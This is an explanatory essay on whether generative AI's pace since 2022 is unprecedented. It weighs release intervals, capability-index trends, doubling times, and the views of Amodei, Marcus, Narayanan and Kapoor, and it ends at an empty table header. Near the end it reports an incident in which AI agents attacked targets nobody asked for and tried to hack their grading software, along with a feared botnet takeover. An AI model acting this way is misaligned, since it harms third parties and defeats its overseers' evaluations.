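# Is the pace of generative AI progress since 2022 unprecedented?

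## What "pace" means and how it is measured

Generative models are AI systems that learn patterns from very large amounts of data and use them to produce new text, images, code or other content. Earlier programs that produced text, such as the 1960s chatbot ELIZA and the software news outlets later used to write routine stories, followed rules written by programmers. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, dates the technical breakthrough to 2017 and the transformer, a design that lets a model use the surrounding words to interpret each word. Public use became widespread in 2022. Companies have since released and improved these models fast enough that many people call the pace unprecedented.

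Eight releases outline the period. The dates from GPT-4 to GPT-5 come from the release table of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

- 22 August 2022: Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which turned a written description into an image. Anyone could download it and run it on a home computer with a good graphics card.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, which held a conversation in ordinary language and wrote to order. Where older programs managed formulaic reports of a ball game, it could produce a passable short story in the manner of Edgar Allan Poe.
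- 14 March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4. By the company's account it scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, on which its predecessor had scored around the bottom tenth.
- 12 September 2024: OpenAI released the first o1 models. They were the first reasoning models, which learn, largely by trial and reward, to work through a problem at length before answering.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a strong reasoning model that anyone could download.
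- 7 August 2025: OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose for itself between a quick reply and a long stretch of reasoning.
- 3 September 2026, the date that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gives: OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose main advance was in operating a computer. OpenAI lists filling in online forms, updating customer records and installing and testing software. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of such work, it scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task in OpenAI's simulations, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.
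- 9 November 2026: Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, released Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the underlying model with formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and with designing three working electronic devices from scratch. These are the company's own claims.

Claude Fable 5.2 is last on the list because it is the newest release to set a record on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later, but Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) puts it at 62 on the index and Fable 5.2 at 65. Which model holds the record depends on the measure used, and so does the pace of progress. On Agents' Last Exam, which covers multi-step professional work, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a new high for GPT-6.2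 Astra, 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2.

### Five meanings of "pace"

People who call the pace unprecedented may be thinking of how often new models appear. The measure for this is the release interval, which is the time between two successive releases, using one stated rule for what counts as a release. It does not measure whether the new model is better than the old one.

They may instead mean that the models improve quickly. The rate of improvement is the gain on some scale of capability divided by the time it took. Epoch AI, for example, combines results from many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks on which models are scored) into a single number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI estimates that the frontier, the best ECI score any model has reached by a given date, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

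A high rate can be steady, though, and many people mean something stronger, that progress keeps getting faster. Testing that requires rates from at least two periods. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the growth rate of the best ECI score rose by 90% in April 2024.

Others are impressed by single leaps, which are usually measured in years of ordinary progress. If a scale has risen by 5 points a year and one release adds 50, that release was worth ten years. Fifty small releases could add the same 50 points over a decade without a leap.

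Some people use "pace" to mean the speed of adoption, or how quickly households and firms take up a technology. A product can spread much faster or slower than it improves. Baily and colleagues use the light bulb and the electric dynamo to illustrate two patterns. The light bulb raised productivity growth as it spread through workplaces, but the extra growth ended once nearly every workplace had bulbs. The dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity, is one of a class of technologies that keep improving after they spread. It also allowed firms to lay out their factories in new ways, which brought further gains. A chart of adoption alone would not show most of this difference.

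An invented example shows how much the five meanings of "pace" can differ. Suppose that over the same four years one industry sells household robots and another sells water purifiers. The robot makers release a new model every month. Each model does 1% more chores per hour than the last for the first two years, and 2% more for the next two. Half of all households buy a robot. The purifier makers release a new model only every two years, but each cleans twice as much water per hour as the one before. 3% of households own a purifier.

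The robots are far ahead in frequency of releases and in adoption. Their rate of improvement has also risen, from about 13% a year to about 27%, while that of the purifiers has not changed. But the purifiers have improved by about 41% a year throughout, and no new robot brought a jump comparable to the purifiers' doubling. After four years, the best robot is about twice as good as the first, while the best purifier is four times as good as the first. Someone who calls the robots' pace unprecedented and someone who cites the purifiers as a counterexample may agree on all of these numbers.

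Generative models show a milder version of the same split. GPT-4 held the top ECI score for about a year, far longer than any model since. But The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes that the faster changes in the lead since then have come with smaller gains in capability.

### Exponential growth, doubling time and S-curves

Yearly percentages compound, which causes much of the confusion in arguments about AI progress. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time, so the time it takes to double, called its doubling time, stays constant. The table shows three invented quantities over six years.

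| Year | Steady doubling | Doublings so far | Quickening growth | Doublings so far | Score on a 100-point test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 25 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 57 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 32 | 5 | 84 |
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 128 | 7 | 95 |
| 6 | 64 | 6 | 512 | 9 | 99 |

Take the steady doubling. On an ordinary chart it appears to take off, because each year adds more than the year before: 1, then 2, then 4, and 32 in the final year. The count of doublings, however, goes up by exactly one every year. A logarithmic scale plots that count. It gives equal ratios equal distances, so the step from 1 to 2 takes up as much room as the step from 32 to 64, and exponential growth becomes a straight line. In symbols, if *x*₀ is the starting value and *T* the doubling time, then

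*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ · 2^(*t*/*T*), and therefore log₂ *x*(*t*) = log₂ *x*₀ + *t*/*T*.

The slope of the line is 1/*T*. It does not change as long as the doubling time does not.

"Exponential" and "accelerating" are different claims, though people often use the words interchangeably. Steady doubling is progress at a constant rate on a log scale. The quickening growth in the table accelerates even on that scale, because from year 3 it doubles twice a year instead of once, and the line bends upward at what statisticians call a breakpoint. Both quantities accelerate on an ordinary scale, so a claim of acceleration means little unless the reader knows which scale is being used.

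Doubling time is the time elapsed divided by the number of doublings. The purifiers doubled twice in four years, so their doubling time was 24 months throughout. The robots needed about 70 months to double when they grew 1% a month, and need about 35 now that they grow 2% a month. The purifiers still double sooner, even though only the robots' growth has accelerated.

Not every scale allows a doubling time. Epoch AI calls an ECI value "an abstract number", and a model that scores 150 is not "twice as capable" as one that scores 75, just as a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C. A gain of 14 points every year shows only that progress on the ECI is steady. By contrast, the 50% time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR, is in minutes and hours of skilled human work, so a doubling has a plain meaning.

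The scores in the last column of the table follow an S-shaped curve. The model improves at a steady rate, with its ratio of right answers to wrong ones quadrupling every year. Yet its score gains 6 points in the first year, 32 in the third and only 4 in the sixth, because scores can't go below 0 or above 100. Real benchmarks behave much like this. Epoch AI fits the same type of curve, the logistic, to the scores on each benchmark, with a model's ECI along the horizontal axis. If the ECI rises in a straight line over time, the score on any one benchmark will rise slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off.

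This flattening is called saturation, and it happens when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A reader who follows a single benchmark may therefore think that progress accelerated dramatically and then stalled, when it did neither.

Adoption has a ceiling too, since the share of households that own a robot can't exceed 100%. But the start of an S-curve looks very much like exponential growth. In the table, the test score almost quadruples in the first year, and nobody could tell from those two points alone where it would level off.

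### Faster than what?

Whether progress is unprecedented also depends on what it is compared with. A technology can move faster than its own past trend, or faster than any earlier technology. The robots did only the first, doubling their monthly gain but still trailing the purifiers.

Researchers can test whether a technology is progressing faster than before by fitting a trend to results from a baseline period and comparing later results with it. Epoch AI did this with ECI scores as they stood on 1 September 2026. It fitted a straight line to the ten models without reasoning training that had the highest score of any such model when they were released, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. That line rises by about 6 points a year. A line through the thirteen reasoning models that set records among reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June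 2026, rises by 14. Epoch also drew a band around each line that should contain the next record 90% of the time, given the uncertainty in the scores and how widely models scatter around the line.

The choice of line can decide the verdict on a model. Extend the non-reasoning line to 7 August 2025, the day of GPT-5's release, and it reaches about 138. GPT-5 scored 150, which puts it nearly two years ahead of schedule. But the line through the reasoning models stands at 150.07 on that same day, and against that line GPT-5 was an entirely ordinary release. (GPT-5 is itself one of the thirteen models behind the line, which flatters the fit a little.)

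The claim "more than twice as fast as before" depends heavily on one model, GPT-4, which starts the baseline. GPT-4 was an outlier when it appeared, about 3 points above Epoch's line for non-reasoning models, and a high first point makes the line flatter. Fitting the same kind of line to the other nine models in Epoch's table gives a slope of about 11 points a year instead of 6. Reasoning models still look faster, at 14 points a year, but by a much smaller margin. This doesn't make including GPT-4 a mistake, because it was the best model for about a year and the baseline covers only twelve months without it.

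Testing the claim that generative models have outpaced every earlier technology requires a reference class, a set of technologies to compare them with, which no baseline of this kind provides. One candidate is the general-purpose technologies, which spread across most of the economy, prompt further inventions and keep improving for a long time. Baily and colleagues, who argue that generative AI qualifies, adapt a list of sixteen from the economic historians Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar. The list runs from the domestication of plants to the internet and includes printing, the steam engine, the railway, electricity and the computer.

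The list is a sensible starting point, but it contains only technologies that historians already knew had changed the world. It would leave out a narrower invention that might have improved faster than any of them for a decade. The choice of start date also matters. Generative AI's progress looks faster when measured from ChatGPT in 2022 than from the transformer in 2017, and a fair comparison with electricity has to start both technologies at the same stage, whether that is the first laboratory demonstration or the first sale. The units must also match. ECI points can't be compared directly with horsepower, so comparisons across technologies rely on doubling times, yearly percentages, years of earlier progress or the share of people who use the technology.

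The claim that generative AI has progressed "faster than any earlier technology" is hard to prove. Showing that a few technologies, such as electricity and the railway, progressed more slowly is not enough, because a single technology that progressed faster by the same measure, over a comparable period of its development, would refute the claim.

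## The main answers and the case for each

Writers on the pace of generative AI mostly defend one of three positions. Some think it is unprecedented. Others agree that progress is fast but see it as continuing trends that began long before ChatGPT. A third group puts less weight on the speed of invention, because new technologies have usually taken decades to change how people live and work. The three groups often mean different things by "pace", so they disagree less than their headlines suggest.

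### The case that the pace has no precedent

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay urging AI companies to slow down, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly that summer. He attributed this mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he found the same speed over a longer period. The case below combines these claims with an argument about how software spreads.

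1. In about four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.
2. Since the summer of 2026 they have improved faster still, mainly because AI does a growing share of the work of building AI. Each better model can help to produce the next one sooner.
3. People can copy software at almost no cost and run it on machines that already exist, so an improvement can reach its users without new factories, railways or power lines.
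4. No earlier technology both helped so much to design its successors and spread with so little construction.

The conclusion is that the pace of generative AI has no precedent. Amodei supplies the first two premises, which compare AI with its own past. The last premise is about the history of technology, and his comparison there is milder. He hopes that AI, if handled carefully, will be the latest in a long line of technological miracles.

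Self-improvement would matter so much because each model could speed up work on the next. Suppose a company takes 12 months to build its first model, and each model helps its engineers build the next in three-quarters of the time. The following models take 9 months, then 6.75, then about 5. The intervals keep shrinking, and on paper the company finishes infinitely many models within four years (12 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 48 months). But if six months of every cycle go to things AI cannot shorten, such as waiting for new chips or for a training run to finish, only the other six months shrink. The models then take 12 months, 10.5, about 9.4 and about 8.5, and the interval never falls below six, so self-improvement at most doubles the company's pace. Amodei says that self-improvement has started, which would be true in both cases.

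Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how AI has changed work inside the company. Staff wrote code and documents themselves until 2023, when they began copying in short pieces of code from chatbots. From 2025, coding agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps) wrote and edited code on their own, sometimes entire files. Anthropic treats AI that fully builds its own successor as a possibility. Amodei does too, and does not describe the process as fully autonomous yet, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", which implies he thought it had not yet arrived.

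Earlier technologies also helped to build their successors. A commenter on the newsletter Roots of Progress (2024) pointed out that Intel's founders drew the layout of their first chips by hand, and that chip designers have since passed more and more of the work to computers. Amodei's argument therefore depends on how much of its own development AI has taken over, and how quickly.

The premise about copying is strongest for models that anyone can download. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Masoud Makrehchi (2025), a computer engineer at Ontario Tech University, observes that nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas AI models spread cheaply once a developer releases their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. An online service can also switch all its users to an improved model on the same day, while an improved steam engine helped only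 the mine that bought it. But training and running the model take data centres, chips and electricity, so AI can improve without new infrastructure only as long as existing computers can handle the better model.

Amodei knows what goes on inside Anthropic better than any outsider, but he also gains if investors believe him. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, makes this point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He notes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and that it is preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei may still be right, but these incentives are a good reason to want measurements from outside the company. Anyone making them would also have to define "drastically faster", since capability has no natural unit.

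### The case for continuity

People who see continuity usually grant that AI is improving quickly. They disagree about where the speed comes from.

1. Generative AI grew out of decades of work on computing and machine learning, and could not exist without it.
2. Its recent gains come largely from more data and more computing power, both of which were growing fast long before 2022.
3. New models, including those that caused alarm, land close to where the existing trend would put them.

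On this view AI's progress, however fast, continues long trends and does not break with them.

*AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, makes the historical part of the argument. It traces computing from the binary logic of the 1930s through mainframes, personal computers, the internet and the cloud. AI has a similarly long history. The mathematics of neural networks dates from the 1940s, the first machine learning from the 1950s, and useful expert systems, which applied the rules of human specialists, from the 1980s. In the 1990s researchers turned from hand-written rules to statistics, and in 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. According to ITIF, highly useful systems appeared only recently because the internet had filled up with training data, processing power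 had grown and cloud computing had become cheap, not because of any fundamental breakthrough.

ITIF also sets a high bar for calling AI revolutionary. It doubts that AI will have as much impact as electricity, which brought lighting, refrigerators, radio and the computer itself. It argues that for most consumers, moving from an offline life to the mobile internet was a bigger change than moving from Google searches to AI prompts.

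A long ancestry is compatible with any speed, though. An idea can sit in the journals for fifty years and then improve tenfold in five. ITIF's denial of a breakthrough is also hard to square with the transformer of 2017, which Baily and colleagues treat as exactly that, or with the reasoning models of 2024. And its comparisons with electricity and the mobile internet concern AI's effect on people's lives, which could be smaller than that of electricity even if the models improved faster than any motor ever did. (ITIF uses the argument to oppose stringent regulation of AI, much as Amodei uses his to call for some.)

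The case for steady inputs is easier to quantify. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, had grown four- to fivefold a year for frontier models since 2010. Even fourfold annual growth would have multiplied it about 16.8 million times in the twelve years before ChatGPT (4¹²). On a logarithmic scale that growth is a straight line, and the 2022 releases fall along it. Makrehchi adds that scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from inputs such as compute and data, continue to hold reasonably well, and that gains still track investment. If so, much of what surprised the public in 2022 had been building for a decade.

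However, steady growth in compute does not guarantee steady growth in capability. Developers can learn to get more out of the same compute, and a new training method can make the best models more capable without faster growth in compute. A steady trend can also be unprecedented, and the one that makes 2022 look ordinary was a sharp break with earlier computing. An earlier estimate from some of the same researchers found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010, compared with about every six months at fourfold annual growth.

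Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry's claims, uses test results to argue for continuity. In May 2026 METR updated its time-horizon chart, on which the newest Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, reached about sixteen hours. As alarm spread on social media, Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI, a broader measure. He pointed out that METR's chart covers only software tasks and is based on a success rate of only 50%. At 80%, the curve has the same general shape but the horizons are much shorter. He also thought that much of the recent gain probably came from tools that developers attach to a model, such as code interpreters and automatic checking, rather than from larger models.

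The argument about tools is more about how AI improves than how fast. A model that writes better software because it can run and check its own code is still better to its users.

Marcus also warned against what he calls the trillion pound baby fallacy. A baby may double its weight in its first four months, but it will not keep growing at that rate. If a seven-pound baby did, it would pass a trillion pounds at the age of twelve. AI's doublings may likewise end when energy or chips run short, or when developers move on to problems whose answers a computer cannot check as easily as it checks code. This is sound advice about forecasts, but it does not cast doubt on the doublings already recorded since 2022.

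How reassuring "not far off trend" is depends on whether the trend is Epoch AI's older line or the steeper one for reasoning models. Marcus also wrote before the summer when, according to Amodei, the latest speed-up began, so both could be right about the months they were describing.

### The case that AI will change the world slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University focus less on trend lines than on what happens after a model is built. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They expect AI's effects to be transformative too, but over decades. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, which would escape the patterns of earlier technologies.

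1. A technology brings its benefits and harms when people put it to use, and not while its developers are still improving it.
2. Between an improved method and a changed economy lie several stages, and each has its own speed limit.
3. Many of these limits lie outside the technology, in organizations, laws and habits, so a better model cannot remove them.
4. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades or longer to pass through the same stages.

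They conclude that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, however quickly researchers invent it.

In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gives an example of each stage and the evidence that would show progress in it.

| Stage | Example | Evidence of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks |
| Innovation in products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much AI helps people do a task |
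| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators |

A benchmark record is evidence only for the top row. In the lower rows, Narayanan's speed limits include the gap between what a system can do and what it does reliably, the time people need to learn a new tool, safety, and changes to organizations and laws. Prospect magazine describes two of the pair's examples. Hospitals have tried AI tools that predict conditions such as sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but the tools often failed in real use. Self-driving cars took far longer than their makers expected because roads present so many unusual situations.

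Narayanan also believes that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing. If systems improve mainly through use, cautious hospitals and slow regulators would slow the development of new models as well as the adoption of current ones.

Jason Crawford's essay in Roots of Progress supports the claim about earlier technologies with a detailed history. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Steam power took more than fifty years to become common in factories and about a hundred to move ships and trains. Farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years after Newcomen's engine.

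Much of the delay came from the limits of the early steam engine. It moved back and forth, which suited a pump but not a mill, so the best way to power a factory with it was to pump water upstream to turn a water wheel. It also burned so much fuel that it was economical mainly at coal mines. James Watt's improved version was still too heavy for a locomotive, and no steam engine became light enough for most farms, which had to wait for the internal combustion engine. Railways even increased the number of horses for a time, because horses were needed to carry goods from the station to the door.

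Inventors had working electric motors in the late 1800s, but factories changed only about fifty years later, for a different reason. Replacing the steam engine with one big electric motor brought little benefit. To gain more, owners had to give each machine its own motor and then rearrange the whole floor around the flow of materials.

Faster invention could shorten the first kind of delay. In 2024 Crawford wrote that AI had little memory or ability to plan, and that developers were still adapting it to use tools such as a browser. Two years later, GPT-6 Astra could operate a computer. By comparison, it took about a century to develop a steam engine that could propel itself. But companies would still have to reorganize their work to use a better model, and in Crawford's history, electricity was slow to spread mostly because factories had to be reorganized.

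Crawford guesses that the transition to AI will take decades. Agriculture took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, and he notes that each transition was faster than the one before. If AI did in a few decades what industry did in centuries, its spread would be unprecedented for a change of that size, though Crawford presents his estimate as a reason for patience.

Narayanan and Kapoor have restated their thesis since 2025 without weakening it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that the thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because a system cannot remove external limits by redesigning itself. It adds that technical progress has been easier to predict than its social effects. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described what AI would look like in 2026, and Narayanan and Kapoor find his technical predictions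 "eerily accurate" and his social ones mostly wrong. *At a glance*, a dated list of their essays, reports that in August 2026 they concluded from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan again spoke of decades, "not months or years". His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, sympathized, recalling that in 2017 he heard someone now famous in Silicon Valley promise that robots would be building skyscrapers on a nearby field within eighteen months. But Mounk objected that something on the scale of electricity still feels "pretty abnormal". Much of their dispute is about the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor call a technology normal because of how it spreads, so the term can include a technology that transforms the world.

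### Makrehchi's five tests

Makrehchi suggests watching five things to tell whether AI is behaving like electricity or computing, or is becoming a singularity, a break after which familiar trends and institutions no longer hold.

| Test | Sign of a normal technology | Sign of a break |
|---|---|---|
| Forecastability | Simple scaling models keep predicting performance | They fail abruptly in many fields |
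| Self-improvement | People still oversee how systems improve | Systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight |
| Governance | Audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm | Harm grows faster than oversight |
| Resources | Compute, energy and data remain limiting factors | Synthetic data and abundant compute remove the bottlenecks |
| Absorption by society | Labour markets, schools and law adapt within years | AI overwhelms them within months |

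The self-improvement test is strict. Even Amodei's account does not meet it, because he does not claim that AI improves itself unsupervised. Forecastability is harder to judge, because a release such as GPT-5 can count for either column, depending on which trend line it is compared with. Forecasts would also fail if progress stalled, but a stall would not be a singularity. The last row has no entry for a society that takes, for example, eighteen months to adapt.

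Makrehchi thinks most present uses of AI fit the normal pattern, but the worst possible outcomes do not. He finds no true singularity in history, not even the printing press or nuclear weapons. He also calls AI the fastest-diffusing technology in human history, but a technology could be normal on all five tests and still spread faster than any other.

### Where the answers agree and where they part

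Narayanan and Kapoor can accept almost everything Amodei says about capability. Someone could believe both that AI models now improve faster than any machine ever has and that hospitals will need thirty years to make good use of them. Amodei partly agrees. Crawford cites him as saying that physical reality, the need for data, the difficulty of some problems and social constraints will all limit AI. But he disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about timing, since he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

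They disagree more about harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks, like benefits, arise when people deploy a system. Amodei's main example is a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software that was grading them, and no business had to reorganize itself before this could happen. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that good computer security is the kind of outside limit they have in mind, but such an attack would not depend on decades of adoption.

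AI progress can also be both continuous and unprecedented, because it can follow its own earlier trend while that trend is faster than any other technology's. The remaining disagreements are largely about facts.

- Has the frontier risen faster since the summer of 2026 than it did after the first reasoning models? Amodei says that it has. If Marcus's reading still holds, new models should keep landing near the existing line.
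- If it has sped up, is AI's work on AI the cause? Since METR reported a speed-up at Anthropic, nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, has suggested that reasoning training simply lifted Anthropic's models about a year later than it lifted OpenAI's. A late arrival of that kind would happen only once, while self-improvement could continue.
- How much of the work of building a model can AI shorten? The answer decides which version of the invented company the real ones resemble, and whether chips and energy cap the pace.
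- Do gains on tests carry over to ordinary work? Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that they carry over far less than popular forecasts assume.
- Can researchers develop artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work, entirely in the laboratory? Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* picks this out in its reading of Narayanan and Kapoor. If the answer is yes, slow customers cannot hold invention back.
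- Has any earlier technology improved, or fallen in price, as fast over a comparable period? If one has, the cases for continuity and for slow change both still stand.
- Does AI pass through the later stages faster than steam or electricity did? Makrehchi counts hundreds of millions of users within two years of release, but trying a chatbot belongs to early adoption, and the electric motor lost most of its fifty years in the stage after that.

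## How often new models are released

Whether release intervals have shrunk depends heavily on which releases are counted. In twelve days of November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI released two models, Google released Gemini 4 Neon and Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the two OpenAI models to 17 November, and Artificial Analysis (2026) lists Neon under 18 November and Inkling 2 Mini under 20 November. Counting every model gives five releases, while counting only those that set a record on Artificial Analysis's index gives one, Fable 5.2.

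### Named generations

The count that goes back furthest takes only the whole-number generations of OpenAI's GPT series.

| Generation | Date | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 11 June 2018 | – |
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 8 |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 15 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 13 |

The intervals between releases have shrunk since GPT-4. The latest is less than half as long as the one before it, but still longer than the eight months between GPT-1 and GPT-2. Anyone who applied this rule when GPT-4 came out would have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down, because the intervals until then were 8, 15 and 34 months.

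With only five intervals, changing one release date can reverse part of the pattern. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the largest version until November, citing the risk of misuse. Using the November date, GPT-2 came 17 months after GPT-1, and GPT-3 came 7 months after GPT-2.

OpenAI also chooses its models' names. ChatGPT launched with GPT-3.5, so the release that made generative AI famous doesn't count under this rule. According to Epoch AI, the ECI rose by 11.4 points between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 and by 11.7 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, without a new whole number in either case. Anthropic kept the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet for an October 2024 version that gained 4.3 points.

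A shorter interval between releases would mean faster progress if each generation improved by the same amount. Epoch AI found dramatic gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. However, it used the benchmarks that mattered in each period and cautions that no single objective measure covers both, so its comparison can't show that the two gains were the same size.

Only OpenAI has sharply shortened the time between major versions since GPT-4. Anthropic took 8 months to get from Claude 2 to Claude 3, then 15 to Claude 4 and 13 to Claude Fable 5. Google's first Gemini 2 model came 12 months after Gemini 1, and Gemini 3 came 11 months after that.

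### Record-setting releases

A count of record ECI scores doesn't depend on which releases companies market as new models. The table lists every model that outscored all earlier ones, from GPT-4 to the last record in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. The gains and intervals are calculated from Epoch's scores and dates.

| Model | Release date | ECI | Gain in points | Days since the previous record |
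|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 126.19 | – | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.51 | 0.32 | 352 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.61 | 1.10 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.80 | 1.19 | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 130.00 | 1.20 | 38 |
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.64 | 6.64 | 84 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 6.03 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.63 | 1.96 | 104 |
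| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.06 | 2.43 | 16 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.51 | 0.45 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | 2.49 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 0.29 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 2.77 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 2.01 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 1.15 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.55 | 2.33 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | 3.16 | 49 |
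| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.48 | 0.77 | 47 |

(Epoch's separate analysis of leads gives o1 98 days at the top, which implies 25 March for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The medians below are the same either way.)

The interval between new top models fell sharply only once, after GPT-4's 352 days in the lead. The next three intervals were 40, 34 and 38 days, and most later ones have been longer. The 16 intervals after Claude 3 Opus have a median of 48 days, in line with the seven weeks that Epoch AI reports. The median was 47.5 days for the first eight of those and 48 for the last eight, but the average fell from 58 days to about 46 because there were no more three-month waits. Such waits may return, since no model in Epoch's table released by mid-August 2026 had beaten Fable 5. Its lead had therefore lasted at least 65 days, the longest since o1's.

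The 17 records added an average of 2.1 points each. Four added less than one point, while o1-mini and o1, the reasoning models of late 2024, together accounted for about a third of the total rise.

GPT-4's long lead is weaker evidence of a slow industry than it seems, because GPT-4 started far ahead. A June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scores 113 on the ECI, about 13 points below GPT-4, and the best model from any other company that spring, Google's PaLM 2-L, scores about 115. By February 2024, Anthropic had reached 126.5. The best score outside OpenAI therefore rose nearly 12 points in nine months, while the highest ECI score overall rose by a third of a point.

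The Decoder describes the lead as having changed hands 17 times since GPT-4, but in eight of the 17 cases in Epoch's September data, one OpenAI model replaced another. One of these models, GPT-5 Pro, had been available to some paying ChatGPT users since August, and developers could connect it to their own software from October.

Many of the leads are also too small to be certain. Epoch AI counts any increase in its central estimate as a new record, and it notes that some leads would last longer if it required a statistically significant gain. A rough version of that test counts a model only if it beats the last counted record by at least three points, about how far Epoch's 90% interval extends on either side of the newest scores. Only eight of the 17 models after GPT-4 then count. The intervals between them are 84, 96, 120, 174, 65, 84 and 49 days, with a median of 12 weeks instead of seven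 weeks. The recent intervals are somewhat shorter, but no model had passed the next three-point mark in the 112 days from GPT-5.5 Pro to mid-August.

Epoch recalculates its whole index as it adds benchmarks and models, so which model leads can change retroactively. In the edition Epoch used for its analysis of leads, GPT-5.5 Pro led with 161.3 and Fable 5 scored 161.0. By September, Fable 5 was ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro.

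### Image models

Image generators have a longer public history than ChatGPT. OpenAI announced DALL-E in January 2021 and DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022. Midjourney opened its generator to the public on 12 July, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion on 22 August. DALL-E 2 came 15 months after DALL-E and was the first of three widely noticed systems to appear in under five months. The table lists the main versions from these three developers, by announcement date for OpenAI's models and release date for the others.

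| Developer | Main versions | Months between them |
|---|---|---|
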